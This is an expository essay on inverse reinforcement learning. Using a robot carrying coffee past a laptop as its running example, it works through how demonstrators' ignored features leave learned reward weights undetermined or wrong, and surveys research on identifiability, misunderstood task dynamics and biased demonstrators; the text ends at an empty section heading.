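# Underspecified features in human demonstrations: how learned rewards miss the intent, and how targeted questions recover it

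## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, from watching someone act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a machine searches for behaviour that scores highly. IRL suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can describe, including many in robot manipulation.

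*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a simple case in which the inference goes wrong. A person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything. The cup passes a laptop, sometimes at a comfortable distance and sometimes close, because it is hard to control tilt, collisions and distance all at once. When the robot later does the job alone, it keeps the cup upright every time but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. The person cared about the laptop, but the demonstrations look just like those of someone who doesn't mind coffee near electronics.

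To state the problem exactly takes a little vocabulary. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour. The simulated version of the coffee task has four: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to a person beside the table, the height of the hand above the table, and how upright the cup is. A trajectory, written τ, is one complete run of behaviour from start to finish (in the simulation, a list of 21 successive arm positions). Adding up each feature along the trajectory gives a short list of numbers, φ(τ). Each feature has a weight, which says how much it counts and in which direction, and the reward of the trajectory is the weighted sum:

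R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ)

Distance from the laptop gets a positive weight here. Height above the table gets a negative one, since the cup should stay low.

In this framework the person's intent is a single list of true weights, θ*, and IRL tries to recover it. That leaves a lot out. In a weighted sum, the hundredth centimetre of clearance counts as much as the tenth, unless someone builds a feature with a cutoff. If no feature measures how fast the cup moves, no choice of weights can express a dislike of sudden jerks. People also change their minds, and two people in the same kitchen may want different things. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that some natural preferences fit no reward function at all. The simplification is still useful because it isolates one failure. In the coffee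 example, every relevant feature is on the list and the true weights exist, but the demonstrations leave one weight undetermined.

### From behaviour to weights

An IRL method has to assume something about how behaviour depends on reward. The crudest assumption is that people always take the best available trajectory, which a single wobble of the cup would refute. Many methods use a softer one, the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

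P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ, β)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person's behaviour follows their reward. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, whatever the person wants. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best trajectory. The normalising term Z adds up exp(β θ·φ) over every trajectory the person could have taken, so that the probabilities sum to one. For a robot arm, that sum is an integral over a continuum of paths, which Merker and colleagues approximate by sampling. Because Z includes the alternatives to the demonstrated path, a wide berth around the laptop is evidence of caring about the laptop only if a narrower path was possible.

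Suppose a person can carry the cup along two paths that are equally good except that one passes 40 cm from the laptop and the other 10 cm. With β = 1 and a weight of 0.1 per centimetre, the wide path earns 3 more units of reward, so the person is e³, or about 20, times as likely to choose it. IRL infers the weight from the person's choices. If the person takes the wide path in eight demonstrations out of ten, the odds are 4 to 1, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weight is ln(4)/30, or about 0.046 per centimetre. If the person takes each path five times, the estimate is zero, and a robot that plans with it, like the coffee robot, has no reason to prefer the wide path.

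The same principle holds with many features and paths, though the arithmetic is heavier. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues showed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the likelihood is highest when the model's expected feature totals equal the average totals in the demonstrations. If the person holds the cup more upright than the model predicts with its current weights, the fitting procedure raises the weight on uprightness until its predictions match the demonstrations.

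A single best estimate hides how much the data leave open. The Bayesian version keeps a whole belief, a probability distribution over possible weights. It starts from a prior, the belief before any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior, the belief afterwards:

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ, β) × P(θ)

If the weight in the earlier two-path example can only be 0, 0.05 or 0.1, each with a prior probability of one third, then after eight wide passes and two narrow ones the posterior probabilities are about 11% for 0, 73% for 0.05 and 17% for 0.1. A weight of 0, which would mean the person is indifferent to the laptop, now looks unlikely, but ten demonstrations haven't ruled it out. If both paths had passed the laptop at the same distance, the posterior would have equalled the prior no matter how many times the person repeated the task.

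Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of learning a reward from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing an optimal controller. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy, a rule for choosing actions, is optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's even though it may never find the expert's reward. They assumed a linear reward over known features and used the example of driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade one aim against another. Ramachandran and Amir published a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. A year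 later, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the exponential model above to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back from training, its predicted routes matched about 79% of the distance driven, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

### What perfect demonstrations leave open

The 2004 guarantee implies that a machine can copy an expert well without learning what the expert wants, because many rewards produce the same behaviour. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. Setting every weight to zero makes all trajectories equally good, so any demonstration counts as optimal. In the noisily rational model, β and θ appear only as a product, so doubling the weights and halving β changes no prediction. An analyst who fixes β in advance also fixes the scale of the weights by assumption.

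*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. Its setting is more general than a weighted sum of four features, because any combination of situation, action and outcome may have its own reward. Two kinds of change cannot be detected from noisily rational demonstrations.

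- **Potential shaping.** Assign each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. Over a whole run these payments cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting point. Every route from the same start gains or loses equally, and behaviour doesn't change.
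- **Redistribution across outcomes.** Suppose a quick turn of the wrist spills the coffee one time in ten. A reward of −10 for each spill and a reward of −1 for each quick turn, spill or no spill, have the same average. A person who plans by averages behaves identically under both.

Perfectly optimal demonstrations are even more ambiguous, because they show which action is best but not how much worse the others are. A noisy demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad it is. A little noise of this kind therefore helps, if the model of the noise is correct.

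Cao and colleagues give a counting argument that some ambiguity must remain. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The demonstrator's action probabilities sum to one in each state, so knowing them all gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 80 numbers for 100 unknowns, so 20 remain free. Those results concern finite sets of states, but a robot arm's states are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a similar result for continuous states, that a fixed environment identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for behaviour that has zero probability.

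### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended application. A robot that will work in the environment where it learned can meet this condition. Skalse and Abate proved that if the demonstrator is noisily rational, all the rewards compatible with unlimited data rank every policy in the same order in that environment. The two spill rewards penalize different things, but they lead to the same way of carrying the cup there.

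If the cup is instead filled to the brim, so that a quick turn spills five times in ten, the reward that penalises spills gives a quick turn an average penalty of 5, while the reward that penalises turns still gives it a penalty of 1. A robot with the second reward may keep turning quickly. Skalse and Abate showed that if the dynamics (the way actions lead to outcomes) differ anywhere between the old setting and the new, the rewards that fit the old data include some that are as far apart in the new setting as their measure of distance allows. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions affect outcomes. The result about dynamics describes the worst case, and it assumes that the reward can vary with how an action turns out.

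Using a short list of features makes the reward much less ambiguous, since four weights are easier to determine than a hundred free rewards, but some ambiguity remains. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that, for linear rewards, what a person can teach in one environment depends on the feature differences that its trajectories can produce. If every possible route passes the laptop at the same distance, neither demonstrations nor comparisons between those routes can reveal how much that distance matters. In the paper's example, two small grid worlds have the same two features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first layout carries over to the second, but teaching only in the second doesn't rule out rewards that can fail in the first.

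Demonstrations from varied settings can close this sort of gap. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) split the error in a new environment into a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a part that more demonstrations in the old environments can't reduce. They tested this with simulated experts in small random environments, measuring how far the learned behaviour fell short in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the shortfall was 0.18. Spreading the same number over ten uniformly diverse environments cut it to about 0.03, and it hardly mattered whether an algorithm actively selected the environments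 or cycled through them. When some of the ten were far more informative than others, the shortfall was 0.13 with active selection and 0.20 with cycling.

So moving the laptop around the table between demonstrations is good practice, but it would not have corrected the coffee robot's learned reward if the person had kept watching the cup. All the guarantees above assume that behaviour follows the reward in the way the model describes, and Skalse and Abate found that the noisily rational model tolerates very little error in this assumption. A wrong value of β is harmless in that the learned reward still ranks policies correctly in the original environment, but this is not guaranteed for any other departure from the model. Being careful about tilt but careless about the laptop is one such departure, because the model uses a single β for both features and would need a separate β for each to be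 accurate.

Repairing the reward then takes four steps, and the order matters. The first is to find the features that matter to the person but about which the demonstrations carry little or no information. The second is to ask the person about those features, which may mean requesting new demonstrations or offering a choice between two trajectories. The third is to combine the answer with the original demonstrations, which are still the best evidence about the cup's tilt. Merker and colleagues built their method around the first three steps. The fourth is to check whether the person would actually want the trajectories that the new reward ranks highest.

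## How an ignored feature ends up undetermined or wrong in the learned reward

To describe a person who attends to some features and not others, Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate one for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Each βᵢ is a per-feature rationality that represents how much the person attended to feature i while demonstrating. When βᵢ is high, the demonstrations reliably do well on that feature. When βᵢ = 0, the feature drops out of the sum, and the person chooses among paths as if it did not exist, even if it matters a lot to them.

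Attention and weight still enter the formula only as a product, so we can learn βᵢθᵢ from the demonstrations but not βᵢ or θᵢ separately. If the product is zero, the person may not have cared about the feature (θᵢ = 0) or may not have been attending to it (βᵢ = 0), and no statistic computed from the demonstrations can distinguish the two cases.

When all features share one β, only the overall scale of the weights is unknown. With a separate β for each feature, that unknown scale can differ between features, so the demonstrations no longer determine how the person would trade clearance against tilt.

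### Why a feature goes untaught

Merker and colleagues name mental load as one cause, and their user study gives some evidence that attending to one feature reduces attention to others. They told all twelve participants about all four objectives, but when the robot then named one feature as uncertain, the demonstrations varied more on the others.

Physical difficulty is another cause. A person who guides a seven-jointed arm by hand can't change one feature and keep the rest fixed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of someone who pushes a robot arm down towards the table and tilts the cup on the way. The person may be paying attention to the cup and still fail to control it.

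The training scene can also be the cause. If the laptop sits in a corner that no path approaches, φᵢ barely changes between trajectories, so the demonstrations provide almost no information about its weight, however attentive the person is. Merker and colleagues treat this case as βᵢ ≈ 0, which is reasonable for the likelihood because the effect is the same. But the remedy is different, because asking the person to pay attention to the laptop won't help until someone moves it closer to the paths.

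### Two features, one of them ignored

Suppose the coffee task has two yes-or-no features: whether the cup stays upright and whether the path keeps clear of the laptop. All four combinations are possible. The person's true weight is 2 on each feature, so both matter equally, but the person watches only the cup, so β is 1 for uprightness and 0 for clearance. The model then predicts an upright cup in e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, of demonstrations and a clear path in half of them. Suppose that in ten demonstrations, the cup stays upright in 9 and the path is clear in 5.

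A learner that assumes a shared β of 1 estimates ln(9/1) ≈ 2.2 for uprightness, which is close to the truth, and ln(5/5) = 0 for clearance, which is badly wrong. The learner can't detect this error from the data, because a person indifferent to clearance would have produced the same even split. Changing the shared β rescales the uprightness estimate but leaves the clearance estimate at 0.

More data reduces the uncertainty around the incorrect estimate of zero for the laptop clearance weight. The standard error of this estimate, the typical size of its sampling error, is 1/√(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63 at ten demonstrations. At a hundred demonstrations in the same proportions it is 0.2, which puts the true weight ten standard errors away. The standard errors for the cup weight are larger, at 1.05 and 0.33, because a lopsided split gives a less precise estimate than an even one.

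A learner that knows the person ignored clearance sets the β for clearance to zero. It then assigns each demonstration a one-in-two chance of keeping clear, whether the weight is 0, 2 or −5. The likelihood is therefore flat, so even a thousand demonstrations leave the learner's belief about the weight unchanged.

In practice a learner would seldom know for certain whether the person was attending. Suppose it considers two possibilities for attention and two for the weight, and begins by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%:

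| Attention to clearance (β) | Weight on clearance (θ) | Predicted share of clear paths | Probability after 5 clear paths in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.4% |

The demonstrations have nearly ruled out the case where the person is attentive and cares about the laptop, but they can't distinguish between the other three cases. The probability that the person cares falls from 50% to about 34%, and it never drops below a third, however many evenly split demonstrations follow. That limit comes entirely from the prior probabilities. If the learner had started with a 90% probability that the person was attending, the same ten demonstrations would have left the probability of caring at about 10%. The learner's conclusion about the laptop therefore depends mostly on what it assumed about attention, and standard IRL is the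 extreme case because it assumes full attention from the start.

### What the robot does with a zero

A robot with a zero weight on clearance can pass close to the laptop much more often than its teacher, who did so about half the time. The teacher chose noisily, but a planner looks for the highest-scoring path, and when clearance doesn't affect the score, any other consideration can decide how close the robot passes.

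Suppose that after the weights are set, the designer adds a small penalty on path length, 0.01 per centimetre, to stop the arm from wandering. Keeping clear of the laptop takes an extra 20 cm, which lowers the reward by 0.2. Under the true weights, keeping clear also adds 2, so the detour is well worth making. Under the learned weights it adds nothing, so the robot passes close to the laptop on every run. A penalty a hundred times smaller would have the same effect, because the learned reward gives no credit for keeping clear. If clearance were measured as a distance instead of a yes or no, the robot would still take the shortest path, and it would carry the coffee over the keyboard whenever the straight line from start to goal crosses it.

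The learner with the flat likelihood isn't automatically safer. If its prior is symmetric around zero and the robot plans with the average weight, that weight is zero and the cup takes the same route. The learner's advantage is that it records which weight is unknown, so the robot can ask about that weight or keep its distance in the meantime.

### Weights borrowed from other features

An ignored feature can also get a weight because it is correlated with a feature the person cares about. In a variant of the example, the arm's geometry means it can either hold the cup upright and pass close to the laptop, or keep clear of the laptop and tip the cup. The person, still watching only the cup, chooses the upright path nine times out of ten.

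Under a shared β of 1, the log odds of 2.2 now have to equal the weight on uprightness minus the weight on clearance. The data constrain only this difference, so weights of 2.2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and −2.2. Learners commonly choose among such pairs by favouring small weights, as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero does, and the smallest pair that fits is 1.1 and −1.1. The negative weight on clearance implies that the person likes having coffee near the laptop. At a table where a path can be both upright and clear, a robot using this reward will still steer towards the laptop. Extra demonstrations at the first table won't correct this, because they only make the estimate of the same difference more precise. A learner that sets β to zero for clearance avoids the mistake because it attributes the whole 2.2 to uprightness and leaves the weight on clearance undetermined.

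Real features rarely vary together so completely, but they can appear to in a handful of demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same scene, with a robot arm handing over a mug near a laptop and a person. One curved demonstration could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. The reward model takes in 19 numbers describing the scene, only some of which matter for any given preference. When it was penalised for responding to the irrelevant ones, it matched the accuracy of a standard language-conditioned model with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations. This suggests that the standard model needed much of its data to unlearn accidental correlations.

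*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to the coffee study, offers more direct evidence that demonstrations can mislead a robot about an ignored feature. Simulated demonstrators ignored one or two features, and the robot then asked a series of questions. Forcing the weights of irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, towards zero improved the reward it learned. Discarding what the demonstrations implied about the ignored features improved it further, which would be unlikely to help if the demonstrations had merely contained little information about those features.

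When people correct a robot by hand, the robot can change a feature's weight in the wrong direction. Losey and colleagues had twelve people physically correct a robot carrying a cup. In one condition, the robot updated every weight after each push. In the other, it updated only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most. The second rule produced significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction, both for the cup's angle and for its height above the table. However, when only the height needed correcting, the second rule led to a worse final height than the first, though a better cup angle.

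A learned reward can also get a feature wrong when nobody ignores anything, because features can be correlated in the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons between trajectories, with labels that came from the true reward. One task was to feed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth (negative on one side, positive on the other) tracked the reward almost as well as the absolute distance did, and the model learned the signed version. The held-out comparisons couldn't expose this error because they also had few approaches from other directions, and the model picked the better trajectory in 97.6% of them. Yet a robot trained on the learned reward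 moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

### When people leave out facts about the world

Besides neglecting part of what they want, people also plan with a faulty or incomplete understanding of the task itself. Suppose the person believes the coffee cup has a sealed lid, but the lid is loose. They may deliberately carry it straight over the laptop every time, and a learner that assumes they know the lid is loose will infer that they don't mind spills.

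*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an early example. Someone walks through a small grid of streets and eats at a vegetarian café, having taken a longer route than necessary. They may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop, or the detour may have been noise. They may also have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. If they firmly believed it was open, the route is most plausible for someone who likes noodles a lot. If they didn't believe it was open, the route is equally plausible whatever they think of noodles. The likelihood is again flat, here because of what the walker believed about the world rather than what they paid attention to.

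Cognitive scientists use the term "construal" for the simplified picture of a task that a person plans with. It leaves out some details, usually to save effort. This adds little to the per-feature model in the laptop example, because if an object affects only the reward, planning as though it weren't there amounts to setting its β to zero. The two ideas differ when the missing detail changes where actions lead, as a locked door or a patch of ice does. The person then follows a plan that would make sense if the detail weren't there, and can follow it very consistently, rather than acting at random with respect to that detail.

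Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who wants a cup of coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food place. The bakery is in an enclosed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise she can get through, so she goes for fast food. An observer who assumes she knows about this route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

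Rane and colleagues propose that the observer infer the reward and the construal together. Write R for the reward, T̃ for the way Alice thinks actions lead to outcomes, and ζ for her observed path:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Standard IRL is the special case in which T̃ equals the true dynamics T. In the joint version, a single trip to the fast food place is consistent both with Alice preferring fast food and knowing about the door, and with her preferring the bakery and not knowing about the door. Other trips can help distinguish these explanations if she walks the long way round unlocked buildings elsewhere, or goes to the bakery when it is in the open.

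They also bound the cost of leaving construals out. Take the policy of an observer who models the construal and that of one who doesn't, and compare how well they do on the true task:

gap ≤ [γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)²] × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the discount factor, |R|max is the largest reward or penalty available in one step, and the last factor is the largest difference between T and T̃ in where any action leads. That difference ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 2. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and stress how fast it grows as γ approaches 1.

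The bound is too loose to be useful in Alice's case. She is completely wrong about the door, so the disagreement is 2, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 180 times |R|max. But total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10 times |R|max, so no two policies can differ by more than 20 times |R|max. At this discount factor, the bound is informative only when the disagreement is below about 0.22, which means the person's picture of the world is nearly right. The bound therefore shows that small misunderstandings have limited effects, but examples are needed to show how much harm a large one does.

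The paper's examples are three small grid worlds, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some square blue blocks. A few cells in the blocks, called notches, are a lighter blue and passable, like the unlocked buildings. Rane and colleagues simulated four people in all three grids, one for each combination of preferred goal and whether the person understood notches. The difficult case is the person who prefers pink and doesn't understand notches. This person can reach pink in only one grid and settles for yellow in the other two. IRL that inferred only the reward assigned yellow the higher value with confidence, while the joint model correctly inferred the preference for pink from the same three paths. For people who understood notches, the two models did about equally well.

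Rane and colleagues also showed the same paths to 100 human participants and asked what each walker preferred. In the difficult case 70% answered correctly, against 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, the average human answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and at 0.757 with the reward-only model, but each correlation rests on four data points, so the comparison is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. Participants, like the joint model, were thus given the right hypothesis. Most could use it, but 30 of the 100 still made the same mistake as the reward-only model. Thinking of the right missing fact unprompted, among the countless facts a person could be missing, is much harder, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded construal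 like theirs would not be enough in real settings.

### Drivers who ignore ice

In the difficult grid case, the reward-only model could at least explain the paths coherently, by inferring that the walker likes yellow. Sometimes none of the rewards the learner considers explains the behaviour well. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, built such a case with simulated drivers on a grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. Driving on ice has no penalty in itself, but the car slips to one side with probability 0.4.

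Each driver chooses which objects to keep in mind, weighing how much noticing an object improves their driving against a small penalty for every object noticed. A bias parameter makes some kinds of object easier or harder to notice. In one scene, three drivers want exactly the same things but differ in how much attention they give to ice. The driver with full attention avoids both patches of ice. The driver with a moderate bias to ignore ice crosses the first patch but goes round the second, and the one with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

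Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trajectories from a driver with the moderate bias, in a different scene, and fitted an IRL model to them. They gave the model the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust for decision noise, random actions and the discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The real driver visited two ice patches between the cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver visited the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also much noisier and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus can make ice attractive, but the fitted driver still plans for slipping, which the real driver didn't expect. The model treated some of the behavior it couldn't explain as noise, making a consistent driver look erratic.

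This is an existence proof. Banerjee and colleagues searched for a scene in which IRL would fail and generated the behaviour with their own model of attention, so the result doesn't show how often human drivers would cause the same problem. It does show that sometimes no reward will mimic a person with limited attention.

They also ran the inference in reverse, taking the reward as known and estimating the biases. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the biases about ice and cones well and the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the drivers mostly kept parked cars in mind whatever their bias, which left little trace of the bias in their behaviour. If people allocate attention this way, they will tend to neglect things that seem safe to ignore during the demonstration. That is somewhat reassuring, but those things may matter once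 the robot is working elsewhere. Someone guiding the arm by hand can ignore a laptop, for example, because they could stop the arm at any moment.

Banerjee and colleagues hold the reward fixed and infer what the person attends to. Rane and colleagues infer both, but they consider only two candidate rewards and one possible misunderstanding. Neither shortcut is available for the coffee robot, because the reward and the person's attention are both unknown.

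### An ignored feature that did little harm

A learned reward can still favour good behaviour when demonstrators neglect a feature. In their simulations of the coffee task, Merker and colleagues set β to zero for each of the four features in turn. They scored the learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, rescaled by the range in the test set. When the demonstrators ignored height above the table, this normalised reward was already high before the robot had asked for anything more. They suggest that trajectories that do well on the laptop, the person and the cup may happen to do well on height too.

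This is another borrowed weight, but here the correlation happens to give it the right sign. If the only possible paths in the two-feature example had been upright and clear or tipped and close, the smallest weights to fit nine upright demonstrations in ten would have been 1.1 and 1.1, and the robot would have kept away from the laptop although no one had taught it to. It would have done so only as long as the correlation held. Merker and colleagues drew their test trajectories from the same simulated table as the training ones, so whatever tied height to the other three features still held during testing.

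## Why ignored features are a different problem from noisy demonstrations

Most methods for learning from people who demonstrate a task badly treat the flaw as some kind of noise. Noise does much less damage to a learned reward than an ignored feature, such as the laptop.

Suppose the same person as before wants an upright cup and a clear path equally, with a true weight of 2 on each, but is now tired, so β is 0.5 on both features. They keep the cup upright in e/(1 + e), or about 73%, of demonstrations, and they keep clear of the laptop equally often. A learner that assumes β = 1 estimates a weight of ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 for each feature. Both estimates are half the true value, but their ratio is right, so the learned reward ranks the paths correctly. A robot that plans with these estimates gets both features right every time, whereas the person does so in about 53% of demonstrations.

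The wrong scale matters only when the learned reward is traded off against something in fixed units. The designer's path-length penalty for the detour around the laptop was 0.2, so the detour is still worth making with a weight of 1. If the penalty were 1.5, the detour would be worth making under the true weight of 2 but not under the learned weight of 1. Multiplying the whole learned reward by 2 would fix this.

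More data also helps with noise. After ten demonstrations from the tired person, each weight estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, so one feature can easily seem to matter much more than the other. After a thousand, the standard error is about 0.07. If the person ignores the laptop instead, more data only narrows the estimates around weights near 2 and 0, which no rescaling can make equal.

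### Fitting the reliability of each person

One improvement is to estimate β instead of assuming it. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and infers β along with the vector's direction. In the two-feature example, β is then the length of the estimated weight vector before this rescaling. The fully attentive teacher's estimates are 2 and 2, so β is about 2.8. The tired teacher's are 1 and 1, so β is about 1.4. The estimates for the teacher who ignores the laptop are 2 and 0, so β is 2. That teacher therefore looks more reliable than the tired one, although of the two, only the tired teacher's demonstrations give the right ratio of weights.

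*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation. A low β near the laptop would describe someone who becomes careless about everything there, including the cup. But the coffee teacher holds the cup steady all the way past the laptop, so a low β would not fit this behavior.

With several teachers, a learner can try to work out who is good at what. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person j their own βⱼ and their own deviation εⱼ from a shared reward. When actions have predictable outcomes, the model is:

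P(τ | θ, εⱼ, βⱼ) ∝ exp(βⱼ(θ + εⱼ)·φ(τ))

This model can represent a person who ignores the laptop by combining shared weights of 2 and 2 with a deviation of 0 and −2. But shared weights of 2 and 0 with no deviation fit that person's demonstrations equally well. The practical version of the method penalises large deviations so that the model doesn't give everyone a private reward and learn nothing in common. This penalty favours the second explanation, which is wrong.

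The method can do better when different people ignore different things. If one teacher ignores the laptop and another ignores the cup, their apparent weights are (2, 0) and (0, 2). With equal βs, a penalty on squared deviations pulls the shared weights towards the average, (1, 1), which has the right ratio. But if everyone ignores the laptop, the average weight on clearance is zero again. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each person's deviations from a distribution centred on zero in their grid-world simulations, which favoured cancellation. Across 121 combinations of noise and bias, their method outperformed maximum entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. They offer no guarantee that it recovers the true reward, and real errors may not cancel, because if a laptop is easy to forget, most people will probably forget it.

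### Ranking demonstrations and bounding their faults

Other methods take a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best and look for a reward that explains the order. Whether this helps with the laptop depends on where the ranking comes from. If the person watches recordings of the ten runs and ranks paths that stay clear of the laptop above those that pass close to it, the ranking supplies the information the demonstrations lacked. It does so because the person has now thought about the laptop, as they would if asked about it.

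Suppose instead that a program produces the ranking by adding random movements to an imitation of the person and treating the more random runs as worse. As the randomness increases, the share of upright cups falls from 88% towards 50%. The share of clear paths starts at 50% and stays there, so the ranking contains no information about clearance.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that ranking also fails when demonstrators are equally good overall but specialise in different things. Their method uses no probabilistic model of behaviour. It takes a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

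In the coffee example, let the two weights be non-negative and add up to 1. The person keeps the cup upright in nine demonstrations out of ten and keeps clear of the laptop in five, so their average shortfall is 0.1 times the weight on uprightness plus 0.5 times the weight on clearance. Under the true, equal weights, this is 0.3. A declared limit of 0.3 allows any clearance weight from 0 to 0.5, which includes the true reward but also a reward that ignores the laptop. A supervisor who judged the demonstrations by the cup alone would declare a limit of 0.1, which allows only a clearance weight of zero.

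Suppose a second person has the opposite habit, and keeps clear nine times out of ten but keeps the cup upright only five times. A limit of 0.3 for this person allows clearance weights from 0.5 to 1. Only the true weights satisfy both people's limits, although neither person demonstrated the task well. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that if the limits are correct and the demonstrators vary enough, the rewards that satisfy every limit can all favour the ideal behaviour, even if nobody comes close to demonstrating it. They also construct cases in which ranking and maximum entropy IRL with a separate β for each person remain wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

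However, a person can only declare the correct limit of 0.3 if they already know how much the close passes matter, which is what the robot was trying to learn.

### Consistent biases

People also make the same mistake repeatedly, which a model of independent random errors handles badly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. If the reward is known, the ordinary noisily rational model treats each day's choice as independent and still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy, with better policies exponentially more likely, and sticks to it. Under that assumption, four days on route A make route A likely on the fifth.

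They tested the model on people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It predicted their actions far better than the ordinary model, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. But they assumed the reward was known and left inferring it to future work. For the coffee robot, the model's main benefit would be less false confidence. Ten close passes by the laptop may be one habit repeated ten times, which would make them much weaker evidence of indifference than ten separate decisions.

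Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns a reward into actions, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids, and some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Shah and colleagues measured what share of the maximum true reward a planner could earn using the inferred reward. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the planner earned 67% when the inference assumed perfect rationality and 80% when it assumed noisy rationality. With a learned bias, the planner earned about 90% when the network could first train on tasks with known rewards, and about 86% when it couldn't.

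Those gains came with drawbacks. When the demonstrator was optimal, inference with either learned network earned about 87%, compared with 98% for inference with an exact planning model, because the networks only approximated planning. Each experiment also used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than anyone will give a robot arm by hand.

Even with a perfect model of the person's bias, a learner could not recover the weight on the laptop. An overconfident driver still responds to danger, but too weakly, so a learner that knows about the overconfidence can infer how much the driver fears a crash. A person who ignores the laptop does not respond to it at all, so the learner needs a source other than the demonstrations to find the weight.

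### Features missing from the robot's list

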